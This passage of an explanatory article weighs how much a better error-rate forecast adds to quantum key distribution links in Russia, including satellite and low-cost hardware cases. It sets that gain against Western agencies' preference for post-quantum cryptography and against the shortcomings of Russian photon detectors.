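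Long networks consist of short links, which produce key faster than long ones would. Pavlov lists 399 trusted intermediate nodes, stations that receive a key over one link and pass it on over the next. If that number is for the full network planned for 2030, the nodes will be about 39 km apart on average. A link of that length has a loss of about 8 dB, compared with up to 20 dB in the tests by Borisov and colleagues. Some links will be longer than average, and the slowest link limits how fast a key can cross the whole chain, so a better forecast would be most useful on that link.

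### Links where a small saving counts

The bits saved in error correction add directly to the final key, so the percentage gain is largest when little key is left. The earlier key-length formula shows how quickly that gain changes. In the table, single-photon bits make up at least 60% of the key, and the correction efficiency improves from 1.368 to 1.349, as in the first live test.

| QBER | Upper limit on single-photon errors | Final key per block, old forecast | Final key per block, new forecast | Gain |
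|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 394,000 bits | 398,000 bits | 0.9% |
| 5% | 6% | 16,000 bits | 23,400 bits | 46% |

The second link is close to producing no key, and a network operator would probably repair it or add a node instead of relying on it. The team also did not test whether its model achieves the same improvement at a QBER of 5%. But the example shows why efficiency matters to people who work on very lossy links.

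Satellite links are the clearest case where a small gain matters, because a pass lasts only minutes and can't be extended. ComNews (26 November 2026) describes a 220-second session between the Chinese satellite Micius and an observatory near Moscow. The session produced about 2.49 million sifted bits and, using a new calculation method from NUST MISIS and its partners, a final key of 271,670 bits. If the link had a QBER of 2% and error correction improved by as much as in the Russian team's first test, the key would gain about 6,700 bits, or 2.5%, enough for 26 more cipher keys. A slower numerical calculation gave 277,100 bits from the same data, so the choice of security calculation mattered almost as much as the improvement in error correction would.

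Forecasting would be hard on a satellite link, though. At the frame length QRate uses, the whole session fills only about 92 frames, and the signal changes throughout the pass. Links through open air have a similar problem, since weather and turbulence disturb them more than they disturb fiber. A moving average lags in these conditions, so a good forecast could help most there, but the team has published no test on either kind of link.

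Forecasting the error rate may also be useful on small processors. RUSSOFT's *Quantum communications from home* (2021) describes a plan by QRate and NUST MISIS for an expansion card that would connect an ordinary PC to a quantum network with up to a hundred other users. On cheap hardware, error correction may be slower than the optics. A forecast that avoids failed first attempts at correction would then raise the key rate by saving time, even if it saved few bits.

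### Post-quantum cryptography

Most users who worry about quantum computers have a cheaper option in post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a set of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems thought to be hard even for a quantum computer. Both PQC and QKD are meant to prevent an attacker who records encrypted traffic today from decrypting it years later. Unlike QKD, PQC can be installed as a software update and also provides digital signatures, which let the parties prove who they are.

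Western security agencies prefer post-quantum cryptography to QKD. In *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, the US National Security Agency advises against using QKD in national security systems unless its limitations are overcome, and does not expect to approve any QKD products for them until then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Quantum networking technologies*, published in August 2025. It will not support QKD for government or military use, which would exclude a pilot like the Russian Treasury's, and it tells other sectors not to rely on QKD alone.

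The French, German, Dutch and Swedish authorities say QKD could have a few niche uses in their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, written shortly before the first PQC standards appeared in 2024. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French agency, ANSSI, gives the example of an extra layer of defense on a link between two fixed points. It adds that spending on QKD should not take resources from the fight against current attacks, very few of which exploit weak cryptography. In September 2026, ANSSI and its G7 partners issued an "urgent call to action" on moving to PQC, announced in ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026).

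The agencies' reasons overlap a good deal:

- **Hardware and cost.** QKD needs special transmitters, detectors and suitable fiber or a clear line of sight. The four European authorities note that it does not suit mobile devices. Pavlov acknowledges a version of this problem: users must be close to the QKD equipment, inside the same secured area. He suggests loading quantum keys onto contactless cards that people can carry to a laptop or phone.
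- **Authentication.** QKD does not prove who is at the other end. Alice and Bob need a secret they already share, or PQC signatures. NCSC accepts that shared secrets can work in controlled environments but considers them hard to manage on a large scale. A railway company's own network is probably closer to the first case than the second.
- **Trusted relays.** Commercial systems typically reach about 100 km, so longer routes need nodes that handle the key in readable form. With nodes 39 km apart, a 1,200 km route would have about 30 of them. Vesti.ru's statement that data on the Russian network "cannot be stolen" is therefore too strong, because anyone who took over one of these nodes could get the key.
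- **Proof and testing.** The physics may be sound while the device is not. Makarov and colleagues agree that no complete security proof covers all the imperfections they list for QRate's system.
- **Interruption.** Anyone who disturbs the light can stop the key supply.

QKD's supporters accept some of this. Renner and Wolf (2023), in *The debate over QKD*, call some of the NSA's objections unjustified and others real today but likely to be solved in the foreseeable future. Their timetable includes the quantum repeater, a device that could extend QKD without trusted nodes. The European authorities consider repeaters fundamental research, so this reply is of little use to someone buying a network now.

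*Applicability of QKD* (2023), which presents the view of the company Terra Quantum, answers the point about interruption with protocols that tolerate more noise and networks that route keys through several fibers. It argues that PQC complements QKD but cannot replace it. The best argument for this is that nobody has proved the mathematical problems behind PQC to be hard, while QKD does not depend on them. The European authorities accept this advantage in theory, but point out that QKD no longer gives absolute security once the quantum key is used in an ordinary cipher, as it is on every fast link. Most people interviewed for DSIT expected QKD to serve as an additional layer beside PQC, but were not convinced that anyone needs it to protect against quantum computers.

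If someone broke one of the PQC methods, the physics of QKD would be unaffected, and QKD would be useful as a second layer on very sensitive links. But users would have other options too. The four European authorities note that PQC schemes based on several different mathematical assumptions are available, and some users can also rely on secret keys delivered in advance.

### What a better forecast can change

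Better error forecasting helps with one of QKD's practical limits, which is how much key a link can produce from the light it receives. It might slightly extend a link's range or keep a noisy link working a little longer, since both depend on how much key is left after error correction. It might also make a cheaper processor fast enough.

Generating about 1% more key does not address the agencies' main objections, which are authentication, trusted nodes, certification and the price of the optics. A government that rejects QKD for those reasons would have no reason to reconsider because of this gain.

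Even for the key rate, detectors are a more pressing problem for Russian manufacturers. Makarov and colleagues warn that some of the original components in QRate's system may no longer be available in Russia. According to the Academy's minutes, Russian-made photodiodes met their own specification but proved inadequate for counting single photons in tests by QRate and another company. A different Russian prototype did count photons, but with 68,600 dark counts a second. At QRate's pulse rate, that is about 220 false clicks per million pulses, compared with one per million in the earlier examples. On a 20 dB link, that many false clicks would push the QBER above 20%, which is too high to produce a key however good the forecast.
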